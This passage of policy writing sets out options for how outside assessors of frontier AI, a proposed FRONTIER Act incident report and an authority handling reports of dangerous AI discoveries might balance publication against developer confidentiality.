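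*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several intermediate options for what outside assessors publish. They could publish nothing, which makes developers more willing to let them in but leaves the public unable to judge the work. They could publish a standard rating, or a full report after the developer has had a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. An agreement could also let the developer block publication of the findings, but not of the assessment's existence, purpose or dates.

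The FRONTIER Act would have officials send Congress anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from 2028. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company was involved. A yearly total would also come too late and be too vague to help anyone protect themselves.

Reports of dangerous AI discoveries could follow a similar compromise. The authority could announce each report within days, giving the general type of danger and the status of the finding. Once the developer had fixed the problem, the authority could publish the details, except any that would help someone reproduce the danger. People would then question how hard a company was looking for dangers if it never appeared in the announcements.
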